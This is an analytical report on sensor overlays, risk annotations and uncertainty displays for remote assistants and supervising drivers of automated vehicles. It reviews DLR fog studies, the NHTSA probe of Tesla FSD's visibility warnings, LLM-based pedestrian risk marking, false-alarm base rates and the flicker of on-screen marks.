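Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have tested adding sensor data to the camera picture in three studies of people acting as remote assistants. The later two measured people's opinions and also their decisions, including how often they sent a vehicle into a collision.

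### Coloured lidar points on a blurred video

In the 2024 study, 117 people watched short clips of real city traffic online. The researchers varied the resolution of the video, because a weak data connection can leave a remote assistant with a blurred picture. Lidar points need much less bandwidth than video, so a vehicle could still send them. Software sorted the points into classes such as vehicles and pedestrians, coloured them by class and laid them over the video. According to a summary in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness and mental workload* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026), the overlay improved objective situation awareness when visibility was low.

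Lidar adds contrast that the camera picture has lost, and colouring the lidar points by object type makes them easier to interpret. For example, the 22 points on a pedestrian stand out from the hedge behind if they are shown in the colour for pedestrians. But if the software misclassifies the pedestrian as a post, the colour misleads viewers.

Bandwidth doesn't affect what a driver sees through the windscreen, so these results apply to drivers only if the overlay also helps when weather reduces visibility.

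### Boxes in the fog

Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues (2025), in *Improving road user perception in adverse weather*, tested this with fog and replaced the points with 3D boxes. Their 34 participants helped an automated vehicle turn left. To avoid clutter, the display put boxes only around road users relevant to the turn. The boxes reduced collisions and improved situation awareness, especially in fog. *Boosting Perception of Relevant Road Users Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, a conference poster on the same design, describes a second task that varied mental workload. The benefits were clearest in fog at moderate workload.

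The 2026 experiment repeated the left turn with 37 experienced drivers and added different camera views. Participants imagined they were assisting a driverless shuttle bus. The bus had stopped at a city intersection because a signal failure had cut off its data from the traffic lights. They watched the oncoming traffic on a large monitor, waited for a suitable gap and pressed a button to start the turn. The cars came at 40 km/h, with 5 to 12 in each lane between gaps. Three gaps of different lengths repeated in a loop.

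Each person completed 24 trials, two for every combination of three camera views, boxes or no boxes, and fog or no fog. Visibility in the fog was 25 metres, which an oncoming car covered in just over two seconds.

| Average | Clear, no boxes | Clear, boxes | Fog, no boxes | Fog, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per trial | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Distance to the nearest oncoming car (m) | 27.2 | 26.9 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
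| Self-rated situation awareness (−14 to 46) | 24.7 | 26.5 | 10.6 | 23.9 |
| Mental demand (1–21) | 10.7 | 10.3 | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| Usability (4–28) | 17.9 | 18.3 | 12.7 | 17.5 |

The article's appendix gives the averages for fog, and the clear-weather columns can be calculated from the overall averages. Without boxes, for example, the distance to the nearest car averaged 23.03 metres overall and 18.83 metres in fog. With equal numbers of clear and foggy trials, the clear-weather average must be

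2 × 23.03 − 18.83 ≈ 27.2 m.

In fog, the boxes brought almost every measure back to about its clear-weather level. In clear weather they made little difference, which fits the explanation that they make up for the contrast lost in fog.

The article defines the collision rate as the percentage of trials with a collision, but some values reach 1.5. The figures are more likely collisions per trial, with participants hitting more than one road user in some turns. Even in clear weather, there was about one collision for every nine trials. Schrank and colleagues suspect that some participants turned when it felt unsafe because crashing had no consequences for them. The comparison between displays is therefore more informative than the collision rates.

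The text and the results table swap the test statistics for the distance to the nearest car. The text gives F = 18.41 for boxes and 23.18 for fog, while the table gives the reverse. The averages fit the table better because the table lists the larger effect size for fog, which changed the distance by 4.5 metres, compared with 3.6 metres for the boxes. Both effects are significant either way (p < 0.001).

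The improvement in situation awareness is less certain than the drop in collisions. Participants rated their own awareness on SART, which also reflects workload. Some of the gain in fog, from 10.6 to 23.9, may therefore be lower workload counted a second time.

### Why decisions took longer

People took an average of 28.3 seconds to start the turn with boxes and 23.5 seconds without them (p = 0.001). Schrank and colleagues had expected boxes to speed up decisions. They suggest that people waited until they were sure they had found everyone with the right of way, which would also explain why there were fewer collisions. Alternatively, dividing their visual attention between the boxes and the video may have slowed people down.

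These times also include waiting for a gap. Someone who rejected a gap had to let at least five more cars per lane pass before the next one, so a few more rejected gaps could explain the extra five seconds even if people read the display just as quickly. Eye tracking, which the researchers recommend for future work, could help separate these explanations.

### The driver's view and views from above

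One of the three camera views resembled what a driver sees. In fog, people using this view caused 0.36 collisions per trial without boxes and 0.12 with them. The other two views, labelled "bird's-eye" and "third-person", showed the intersection from above. Their rates in fog were 0.23 and 0.65 without boxes, and both were 0.12 with them.

It is unclear which camera produced which of these two results. In the text, the bird's-eye view looks straight down and the third-person view looks from above and behind the vehicle. But the table of camera positions lists the camera pointing straight down, 30 metres above the ground, as the third-person view. If the results use the table's labels, the overhead camera did worst, which would make sense because the fog hid everything beyond 25 metres. The researchers also warn that the bird's-eye view was associated with lower performance, although the view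 labelled bird's-eye in the results had the fewest collisions in fog.

Participants decided about three seconds faster with the bird's-eye view than with the third-person view (p = 0.021), but the same doubt about the labels applies to this comparison. The choice between overhead views probably matters more to remote assistants than to drivers, and the result for the driver's view does not depend on the labels.

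### Sensors have to work in the fog too

The boxes can replace lost contrast only if some sensor still detects the road users. Suppose that visibility means the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains, which is a common definition. With a visibility of 25 metres, the contrast left at distance d is

0.05^(d ÷ 25).

For an oncoming car 50 metres away, this gives 0.05², or 0.25%, far too little for a person to see. A lidar sends out its own light, which has to pass through the fog twice. If the fog weakens it as much as it weakens visible light, the echo from 50 metres away has 0.05⁴, or about six millionths, of its strength in clear air. A lidar would probably miss many distant cars in fog this thick. Radar would do better, because its waves are several millimetres long and pass the tiny fog droplets with little loss. But radar is worse at outlining a pedestrian or telling one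 from a post.

The boxes shown to participants probably did not have these problems. The researchers built the scenes in Unreal Engine, a program for making video games that tracks the exact position of every simulated road user. The article calls the boxes a visualisation of sensor data but describes no simulated sensors, missed road users or false boxes. The experiment therefore shows how much boxes can help people in fog when the boxes are correct, but a real car might not be able to produce correct ones.

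The 2024 study used real lidar data, but it lowered the video's resolution instead of testing fog. The DLR poster notes that a highly automated vehicle's usual sensors can generate the data for the boxes. That may be true on many days, but Aksoy (2025), of Lund University, warns that fog, rain and snow substantially affect the main sensing technologies, and that developers have trained and tested most automated vehicles mainly in good conditions.

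A car could estimate how reliable its sensors are. This was a central question for ROADVIEW, a research project described in CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*, which developed visibility detection and a way to adapt how the car combines data from its sensors. A display that used such an estimate could show the driver that the boxes had become unreliable or that the car could no longer detect pedestrians beyond a certain distance.

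### What would change for a driver

Boxes around detected objects could also help drivers a lot in fog, since a driver looking through the windscreen loses sight of the same distant objects as a remote assistant watching through a camera. At 50 km/h, a driver with 25 metres of visibility has 1.8 seconds between seeing a stopped car and reaching it. If radar detected that car at 80 metres and a windscreen display marked it immediately, the driver would have 5.8 seconds.

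The DLR participants had much more time. Their bus was stationary and had sent a request for help, so they knew there was a problem and could wait almost half a minute. A supervising driver gets no such request and may have only a few seconds. The effect of boxes under those conditions is still untested. The participants were also mostly young and interested in technology, and 21 of the 37 had already taken part in remote-operation studies.

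Boxes around detected objects also do little to help drivers notice the automation's mistakes in fog. If the software has detected a stopped car, the automation will probably brake by itself, and the box mainly explains why. If the software has missed the car, there is no box, and the driver cannot see the car through the windscreen as in clear weather, so the view looks the same as an empty road.

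Drivers might also go faster in fog because the boxes make them feel that they can see. They would then have even less time to react to anything the sensors missed. A display for drivers would therefore have to show the sensors' current range as well as what they have detected.

### Crashes without a timely warning

If a car has no radar or lidar to restore contrast that its cameras have lost, warning the driver that the cameras are degraded matters even more. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which relies only on cameras, fails to give this warning.

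Four crash reports prompted NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. When it closed that stage in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The conditions of concern include glare and airborne dust. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

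Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras were degraded. In June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA, it began developing an update to that software. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thinks Tesla may have underreported such crashes, because gaps in the company's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for them.

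The investigation is now an engineering analysis, which NHTSA (2026) estimates covers 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). Opening the analysis does not establish that the system is defective. The agency was also checking whether six more crashes were related.

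In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla questions about what drivers see and hear. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter warning can be less annoying if it often appears needlessly, but a driver watching the road is more likely to miss it. NHTSA also asks whether Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was accurate when he claimed that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". He posted this in reply to someone who had written that the system struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

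The agency also wants Tesla to recreate what the car's screen would have shown just before and during each crash. These recreations could show whether the vehicle ahead disappeared from the rendered scene. Live video from the same camera might at least have shown the glare or dust. A driver with sunglasses or a sun visor may see the road well while glare obscures the camera's view, and so have little reason to suspect a problem.

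Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including the one about the recreations (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The answer to the question about the yellow alert was still due in August. The investigation was ongoing in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

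## How risk annotations are chosen, and what happens when they are wrong

In the fog experiments, the DLR researchers decided in advance which road users mattered for the left turn and put boxes around only those. A car on the street has to make this selection itself, several times a second, from all the objects it has detected. A wrong selection can draw the driver's eyes to someone waiting for a bus, or leave a pedestrian who is stepping off the kerb unmarked.

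### Time to collision and crossing paths

The simplest measure of danger is time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The pedestrian 40 metres ahead is walking across the road, so the gap closes at the car's speed of 50 km/h. The time to collision is therefore 2.9 seconds.

For vehicles moving in the same direction, time to collision is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car doing 110 km/h that is 60 metres behind a lorry doing 88 km/h closes the gap at 6.1 m/s, so its time to collision is 9.8 seconds. The measure fails when two vehicles drive close together at the same speed. Their time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing, but a driver ten metres behind the lorry could not react in time if the lorry braked hard.

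Time to collision also ignores direction. A lamp post beside the road 40 metres ahead has the same 2.9-second time to collision as the pedestrian. To account for direction, software can predict where each object is going and check whether it will be in the car's path when the car gets there. The pedestrian starts 2.5 metres from a path 1.8 metres wide, so the car hits them if they walk at between 0.86 m/s (just entering the path as the car arrives) and 1.48 m/s (just leaving it). If the software estimates their speed at 1.4 m/s, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the probability of a collision is about 66%. A system with a 50% threshold would mark this pedestrian, but one with a 70% threshold would not.

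Neither calculation helps with someone standing at the kerb, whose predicted path never crosses the car's. A human driver would notice that the person is looking at a phone or that a child is chasing a ball. Developers can train networks to predict what people will do from recorded movements and postures, but Xiang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary Co-Driver*, argue that these methods often perform poorly in unpredictable traffic. They used a large language model instead, hoping to benefit from its general knowledge of how people behave.

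### Asking a language model who is dangerous

The system starts with dashcam video. One program detects pedestrians and vehicles and gives each a number that stays the same from frame to frame. Others separate the road from the pavement and estimate distances. The system then describes the scene in words, including where each pedestrian is, what surface they are on, how near they are and whether they are moving fast or slowly. It sends this text to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with instructions and a few worked examples. The model returns the numbers of the pedestrians it classifies as risky, and a head-up display marks those pedestrians.

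The text describes a pedestrian as "very near" within 5 metres, "near" up to 10, "medium" up to 15, and "far" or "very far" beyond that. These labels don't depend on the car's speed. At 50 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in 1.1 seconds and needs about 26 metres to stop, assuming one second to react and hard braking. The text given to the language model would therefore describe the pedestrian 40 metres away as "far" or "very far", although at that speed the car would reach them in 2.9 seconds.

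The model also depends on the programs that run before it. On a set of annotated street videos, the detector found only 57.5% of the pedestrians, though Xiang and colleagues point out that many of those it missed were distant and relatively safe. An experienced driver who checked 100 images judged the outlines of the road 97% accurate and those of the pavement 54.8% accurate. The lower figure matters because the system is meant for people on the pavement.

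Two experts then rated the system's choices in 50 clips, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 7 (extremely aggressive). The average was 3.07, which the researchers interpreted as reasonable and slightly cautious. But an average near the middle can also result from some clips having too many marks and others too few.

The first version took 16.76 seconds to process two seconds of video. Xiang and colleagues estimate that newer components would cut this to 2.29 seconds, although the three times they list add up to 1.99. They conclude that drivers would still have more than 1.5 seconds to react. But that isn't true for the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, because if the system needs 2 to 2.3 seconds after the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the driver has only 0.6 to 0.9 seconds left to react when the mark appears.

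Forty-one licensed drivers tried the display, and 36 provided usable data. They were young and inexperienced, averaging 21.6 years old and about 400 km of driving a year. They watched recorded drives from a mock-up cockpit, so their role was closer to a supervising driver's than that of many passengers in other studies, but they could not affect what the car did. Each person saw five clips with each of three head-up displays and answered questions based on SAGAT.

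| | Speed, time and route only | With marks on threatening vehicles | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about pedestrians (p = 0.01) | 55% | 60% | 67% |
| Correct about all objects (p = 0.70) | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Self-rated workload (p = 0.02) | 10.2 | 6.1 | 9.9 |

The marks helped people notice pedestrians, as intended. The researchers write that the displays had no significant effect on workload, but their own p-value contradicts this. Marking only a few vehicles may have made the drive easier, and also marking roadside pedestrians may have cancelled that benefit, but the article does not compare the displays in pairs. The test used recorded clips, so it cannot show how a two-second delay would affect drivers in live traffic.

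### Thresholds, colours and the number of marks

Most risk displays use one or more thresholds. In a simulator study of Level 2 drivers, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023, *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*) used an alert for vehicles ahead that sounded when the time to collision fell below 4 seconds and again below 2 seconds. At 50 km/h, those thresholds correspond to 56 and 28 metres for a stationary object. If a display changed colour at the same thresholds, the pedestrian at 40 metres would be yellow and turn red at 28 metres, when the car could only just stop.

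According to the article, the researchers divided the distance by the car's own speed, which gives the time gap to the vehicle ahead rather than the time to collision. With that formula, a driver travelling at 90 km/h would hear the alert 100 metres behind another car, even if the gap was not closing. If the description is accurate, drivers would have heard many needless alerts.

The same colour can also mean different things on different displays. In Visionary Co-Driver, a red triangle marks a risk on the road and yellow corners mark a risk beside it, so the colour shows where the risk is rather than how serious it is. Lindemann and colleagues used yellow for possible hazards and red for direct threats. In the radar display by Yan and colleagues, red indicated sensor uncertainty, and Monsaingeon and colleagues used red to show that the automation was about to reach a limit. A driver who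 changes cars could easily think a red mark means a dangerous object when it means sensor uncertainty.

Designers also have to limit how many marks appear at once. Xiang and colleagues merge the marks of neighbouring pedestrians into one and use eye tracking to shrink a mark after the driver has looked at it. Arcs at the edge of the display point to risks the driver hasn't looked at yet. This keeps the view clear, but the driver may look at a mark without understanding the danger, and the pedestrian may start walking just after the mark has shrunk. Marking only the three highest-ranked objects would be simpler, but a fourth dangerous object would then have no mark and would look as harmless as the parked cars.

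### Why most flags are false

Truly dangerous objects are rare among all those that a car passes, so even an accurate system produces mostly false flags. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the software flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 candidates, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are harmless. The software flags 95 of the dangerous ones and 1,998 of the harmless ones, so the share of correct flags is

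95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%,

or about 1 in 22. For half of the flags to be correct, the software would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless objects.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row of the table repeats the example, and the other rows use invented values for a stricter and a more lenient version of the same software.

| Threshold for a flag | Dangerous objects missed, of 100 | Harmless objects flagged, of 99,900 | Correct flags |
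|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 200 | 1 in 3.5 |
| Medium | 5 | 1,998 | 1 in 22 |
| Low | 1 | 4,995 | 1 in 51 |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low means the software misses four fewer dangerous objects but produces about 3,000 more false flags. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but for any given software the designer has to decide how many false flags to accept for each miss avoided.

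The proportion is even lower for a supervising driver, because the automation usually brakes for a danger it has flagged. If it handles 99 of every 100 correctly flagged dangers, only about 1 flag in 2,200 requires the driver to act.

Some of the remaining flags are more useful than others. A flag on a child playing with a ball beside the road counts as false if nothing happens, but most drivers would probably consider it sensible. They may be less tolerant of a flag on a litter bin. The experts who rated Visionary Co-Driver therefore judged whether a warning was reasonable, not whether a collision followed.

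### What drivers do with unreliable warnings

People respond less often to warnings after many false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite repeated evidence for it, but also three simulator studies in which people braked sooner with warnings than without them, even with false-alarm rates above 20%. If those rates are the share of warnings that were false, they may still be far below the 95% in the example, so drivers might not tolerate the medium threshold.

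Song and Wolfe cite two analyses of police-reported collisions in which production cars with forward collision warning crashed less often. These systems warn only of imminent collisions, which keeps the number of warnings down. Song and Wolfe also cite an on-road study in which drivers with such warnings reacted faster when they got too close to the vehicle ahead, but tended to follow at shorter distances, perhaps because they relied on the warning to make up for the smaller gap. These findings concern collision warnings in general, not marks for supervising drivers.

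Earlier warnings give drivers more time, but the software must predict further ahead, which causes more false alarms. Song and Wolfe measured the benefit of an early warning with 46 drivers aged 18 to 25. They watched dashcam clips of one to five seconds and pressed a key to show whether a hazard was on the left or right. In some clips, three beeps sounded between half a second before the hazard began and a tenth of a second after.

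When beeps started half a second before a hazard, people responded on average 77 milliseconds after the hazard began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps and the hazard started together. The difference is about 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 3 metres. People also responded faster with the later beeps than with none. The earliest beeps reduced accuracy by about three percentage points, but it stayed above 90% in every condition. However, every clip contained a hazard, so no warning was false and participants had little reason to ignore the beeps.

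### Hazards that have no mark

In one part of that experiment, only four-fifths of the clips had beeps. Participants responded about as quickly in the clips without beeps as in a separate block that had none (p = 0.95). Missing warnings therefore did not measurably slow responses, at least among people who knew that a hazard was coming.

A visual mark could do more harm than a beep because it points to a particular place. The beeps signalled when to look but left people free to search the whole scene. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards*, tested visual cues that pointed to a location in road videos. According to Song and Wolfe's summary, these cues made people faster even when only half of them were right, but cues in the wrong place drastically reduced how accurately people located the hazard. Song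 and Wolfe think this loss of accuracy could far outweigh the gain in speed. A car that marks the person at the bus stop but misses the pedestrian stepping off the kerb would create much the same situation.

A simple model of looking suggests how much might be at stake. Suppose that there are ten objects in the street, one of them is dangerous, and the driver has time to look at four. Without marks, the driver has a 40% chance of looking at the dangerous one. Now suppose that the software marks three objects and the driver always checks these first. If the dangerous object is marked, the driver is certain to look at it. If it isn't, the driver has one look left for the seven unmarked objects, and the chance falls to

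1 ÷ 7 ≈ 14%.

If the software marks the dangerous object 95% of the time, the driver finds it in almost 96% of cases overall, compared with 40% without marks. But the supervising driver is needed most in the other 5% of cases, where the marks reduce the chance of noticing the object from 40% to 14%. The real effect is probably smaller, since drivers don't follow marks as strictly as this calculation assumes and an object moving into the lane attracts attention by itself.

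People can also miss something directly in front of them while focusing on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention*, a laboratory study, found that two visual tasks in the same place interfered with each other, and warns that graphics laid over the road could make drivers miss sudden threats. Participants had to report on every trial whether an unexpected shape had appeared, which probably kept them watching for it. Drivers get no such reminder, so the study predicts more interference on the road. But the study did not test driving, and marks on real hazards may interfere less than an unrelated task.

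Drivers who tested Visionary Co-Driver did not become significantly worse at noticing features of the surroundings other than pedestrians and vehicles (p = 0.64). This is mildly reassuring, but 36 people could easily be too few to reveal a small loss, and most of those features were probably not hazards. A proper test would leave some dangerous objects unmarked and compare how often drivers noticed them with and without marks on other objects.

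### Wrong labels

A mark can also be in the right place but have the wrong label. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States short simulated rides online, with explanations spoken aloud and written on the car's dashboard display. Each person saw nine situations three times: once with a correct explanation, once with a wrong reason ("cyclist" for a pedestrian), and once with both the action and the reason wrong. The car drove correctly and in the same way all three times.

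| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All differences between the columns were significant (p < 0.001). Wrong descriptions that would have led to an accident if the car had acted on them lowered confidence by almost half a point more than harmless ones did. Watching the same ride three times probably made the mistakes more obvious than they would be in normal use, and perhaps more annoying.

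Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving itself lower. A supervising driver could be justified in losing some confidence, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may predict the wrong speed or path, and an error that causes no harm once may matter at the next crossing. In an end-to-end car, though, a wrong label may be weak evidence of how the car will brake.

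Designers can hide labelling errors by using vaguer words. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 people each took three rides of about four minutes as passengers in a virtual city. On one ride, the car announced only "vehicles", "road users" and "traffic signs", which concealed any mistakes. On the other two, it used specific names for objects, and got 1 of 22 announcements wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. The car drove correctly on all three rides.

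| Average rating (1–7) | Vague | Precise, 5% errors | Precise, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Frequent errors made passengers feel less safe and more anxious than rare errors did. According to the abstract, vague explanations also made passengers feel less safe, but the difference in perceived safety between vague explanations and precise ones that were rarely wrong was small and not significant. The urge to take over differed significantly only between the ride with vague explanations and the ride with 50% errors (p = 0.017).

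Omeiza and colleagues ask whether passengers benefit from hearing about mistakes that do not affect the drive, such as a van labelled as a bus. Supervising drivers have more reason to know about these mistakes, because a car that often mislabels objects needs closer watching. A display for them could show only the distinctions that affect driving, so it would separate pedestrians from posts but not vans from buses.

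### Showing that the automation is unsure

A display could indicate when its marks are likely to be wrong. Two experiments from 2013 tried this with a picture on the instrument panel. *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze's 2019 doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, summarises both. Beller and colleagues used a stylised face with gestures that appeared when the automation was uncertain, while Helldin and colleagues showed several levels of uncertainty. In both experiments, drivers with the display kept a larger safety margin when they took over. Trust was higher with the face, but not with Helldin and colleagues' display.

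Kunze's own display showed a heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as simulated fog thickened. He tested 34 people in a Level 3 car on a motorway, half of them with the display. The participants worked on a visual search task until the car requested a takeover because a stopped vehicle was blocking the lane.

With the heartbeat display, trust in the automation rose as the fog thinned, from 43% with about 400 metres of visibility to 77% with about 1,000 metres. Without it, trust did not change with visibility, although everyone could see the fog through the windscreen. Of the display's effects, this link between trust and visibility comes closest to calibrated trust. After the takeover request, the smallest time to collision was 2.8 seconds with the display and 1.6 seconds without it (p = 0.032).

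People with the display also answered 68% of the questions about surrounding traffic correctly, compared with 49% in the other group. The reported p-value (0.037) is too low, because the test treats the four answers from each person as if they came from four different people.

These benefits required more effort, which participants rated at 5.5 out of 7 with the display and 3.7 without it (p < 0.001). Liu writes that people found the display more mentally demanding, but the thesis reports no significant difference. In the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, participants spent 12% of the time, or 4.8 seconds, looking at the heartbeat. Kunze regards this as a drawback even for fallback drivers. Supervising drivers would have to take all of that time away from watching the road.

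He therefore developed a second display that people could notice from the corner of their eye. It required fewer glances and less effort than the heartbeat and kept the benefits for trust and driving. For marks placed directly on the road scene, he asked people to sort designs by how much uncertainty they seemed to express. People sorted most consistently when the designs varied in colour and animation, which suggests that drivers could learn a colour scale for uncertainty if designers did not already use the same colours for danger.

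Monsaingeon and colleagues tested a related idea with 40 drivers aged 39 to 65 who supervised a simulated Level 2 car. The automation suspended steering in some sharp bends, in thick fog, where the lane markings had worn away and when traffic ahead slowed sharply. Half the drivers had a basic display. The others had a cloud on the instrument panel that grew and turned from yellow to red as the car approached one of these situations, with a short text about the cause and what to do. They also heard sounds and felt the steering wheel vibrate. Everyone practised over three weekly sessions.

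The additional signals increased workload from 16.2 to 21.6 out of 60 (p = 0.012). Workload fell with practice in both groups, but the gap between them did not narrow significantly. Drivers with the signals knew more about the car's limits in bends and traffic jams, but not in fog or on roads without markings. They kept closer to the centre of the lane than the other group only after the automation had suspended in fog. The text swaps the two averages for this result, but the table supports the researchers' reading. In bends, the additional signals made drivers look at the instrument panel about five times as much just before the steering was suspended, but did not improve their steering afterwards.

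Their trust also rose more over the three weeks (p = 0.017). Monsaingeon and colleagues count this as a success and suggest that information about the automation reassures drivers. But it is hard to call the trust better calibrated when the drivers' steering improved in only one of the situations. The drivers also received the cloud, text, sounds and vibrations together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of showing the limits from those of the steering wheel's vibrations.

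The extra load counts against uncertainty displays but does not rule them out. Even the higher workload in the Level 2 study was in the lower half of the scale, and Monsaingeon and colleagues argue that a slightly harder task may prevent underload. Where the display is placed probably matters more, since much of the disadvantage in both simulator studies came from looking down at the instrument panel.

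Marking uncertainty on individual objects also clutters the display. Suppose a display uses a solid outline for objects above the medium threshold in the earlier example and a faint one for those between the low and medium thresholds. The faint outlines would cover 4 dangerous objects and 2,997 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 750 would mark a dangerous object. Drivers would soon learn to ignore them. A single indicator for the whole system, like Kunze's heartbeat, avoids this clutter but cannot show where to look.

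Either kind of display works only if the software can detect when its output is uncertain. Kunze's simulator set the heartbeat directly from the visibility, so the driving software did not have to assess itself. On the motorway at dusk, a detector that finds nothing unusual in the lane ahead may report high confidence that the lane is empty, and the heartbeat would stay calm as the car approached the pallet.

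## Distraction and fatigue from annotations that change quickly

Annotation instability means that marks on the display appear, vanish, jump or change class although the scene has hardly changed. For example, the display might draw a coloured box around a pedestrian who is standing still at the kerb. The box could then disappear for a tenth of a second, come back slightly to the left, and switch to the colour for cyclists and back again.

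If a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the box around the pedestrian turns red, the driver should notice at once. But from the corner of the eye, a useful change looks much like a meaningless one, so the driver may have to look at the display to tell which it was.

### Why marks flicker

Marks often flicker because the confidence value is close to the threshold for showing them. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the detector's confidence in a pedestrian over six successive frames is 0.46, 0.53, 0.48, 0.55, 0.49 and 0.52. The mark switches on or off five times in half a second, although the confidence never changes by more than 0.07 between frames.

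Marks also vanish when the software loses track of an object. If a van briefly hides the pedestrian, the tracker may drop them and then treat them as someone new. An object's class can change when a person fits two categories, such as someone pushing a bicycle. In a rendered scene, the whole figure may then turn from a pedestrian into a cyclist and back. Small measurement errors make marks jitter. At 40 metres, an error of 10 centimetres shifts a windscreen mark by 0.14 degrees, a fifth of the pedestrian's width.

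*Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) describes another cause. The display put an icon above each pedestrian to show whether the person was likely to cross. The software estimated postures from the video and sometimes found several implausible ones for the same pedestrian, which had made the icons flicker in earlier work. The researchers therefore deleted any box that overlapped another by 95%. This removes duplicates within a frame but doesn't stop an icon from changing between frames, and viewers still complained about flickering.

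### How often marks vanish

Consider a display that updates 10 times a second and marks 8 objects. The software misses each object in 10% of frames, and for now the misses are independent of each other. A mark vanishes whenever the software detects an object in one frame and misses it in the next, which happens

8 × 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 7.2 times a second.

Most of these marks come back a tenth of a second later, so marks also appear suddenly about seven times a second, or 432 times a minute. If a new hazard turns up once a minute, only about 1 appearance in 430 deserves the driver's attention.

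Now suppose the display removes a mark only after three missed frames in a row. Marks then vanish

8 × 10 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.072 times a second,

or about once in 14 seconds. In return, the mark of an object that has really gone stays on the screen 0.2 seconds longer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres.

This is too optimistic, because real misses cluster. A low sun or a dark coat that causes a miss in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Suppose the software still misses 10% of frames overall, but the chance of a miss is 70% right after another miss. The chance of a miss right after a detection must then be 3.3% to keep the total at 10%. Without a filter, marks vanish 8 × 10 × 0.9 × 0.033 ≈ 2.4 times a second, less often than before. But about half of these gaps (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) last at least three frames, so the filter removes only the other half.

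| The display removes a mark after | Vanishing marks, independent misses | Vanishing marks, clustered misses | Extra time on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missed frame | 7.2 a second | 2.4 a second | None |
| 3 missed frames | 1 in 14 seconds | 1.2 a second | 0.2 s |
| 11 missed frames | Practically never | 1 in 15 seconds | 1.0 s |

When misses are clustered, the display has to wait for 11 missed frames before removing a mark to be about as steady as in the first calculation. A mark can then stay on screen for a second after its object is gone, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. Developers who assume that misses are independent will therefore greatly overestimate how much a short filter steadies the display.

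### Steadier marks and what they can hide

Using separate thresholds to show and remove a mark reduces flicker when confidence hovers around one level. If a mark appears at 0.5 and disappears only below 0.35, the pedestrian in the six frames gets a mark in the second frame and keeps it. The mark would also stay on if a low sun reduced the confidence to 0.39. But a shadow whose confidence reaches 0.5 once also keeps its mark until the confidence drops below 0.35.

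A minimum display time has a similar drawback. If every mark stays for at least a second, a shadow that the software mistakes for a person in a single frame stays marked for a full second instead of a tenth of a second. Waiting for two more frames before showing a mark would filter out many such errors, but a child running out from behind a van would be marked 0.2 seconds later. It may be best to show marks quickly for objects close to the car's path and to wait for confirmation everywhere else.

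Averaging an object's position over several frames reduces jitter. Over five frames, random errors of 10 centimetres shrink to about 4.5 centimetres (10 ÷ √5). However, the average position is 0.2 seconds old, so the mark trails a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s by 28 centimetres, more than half a body width. A tracker that also estimates speed can correct most of this lag until the pedestrian stops or turns.

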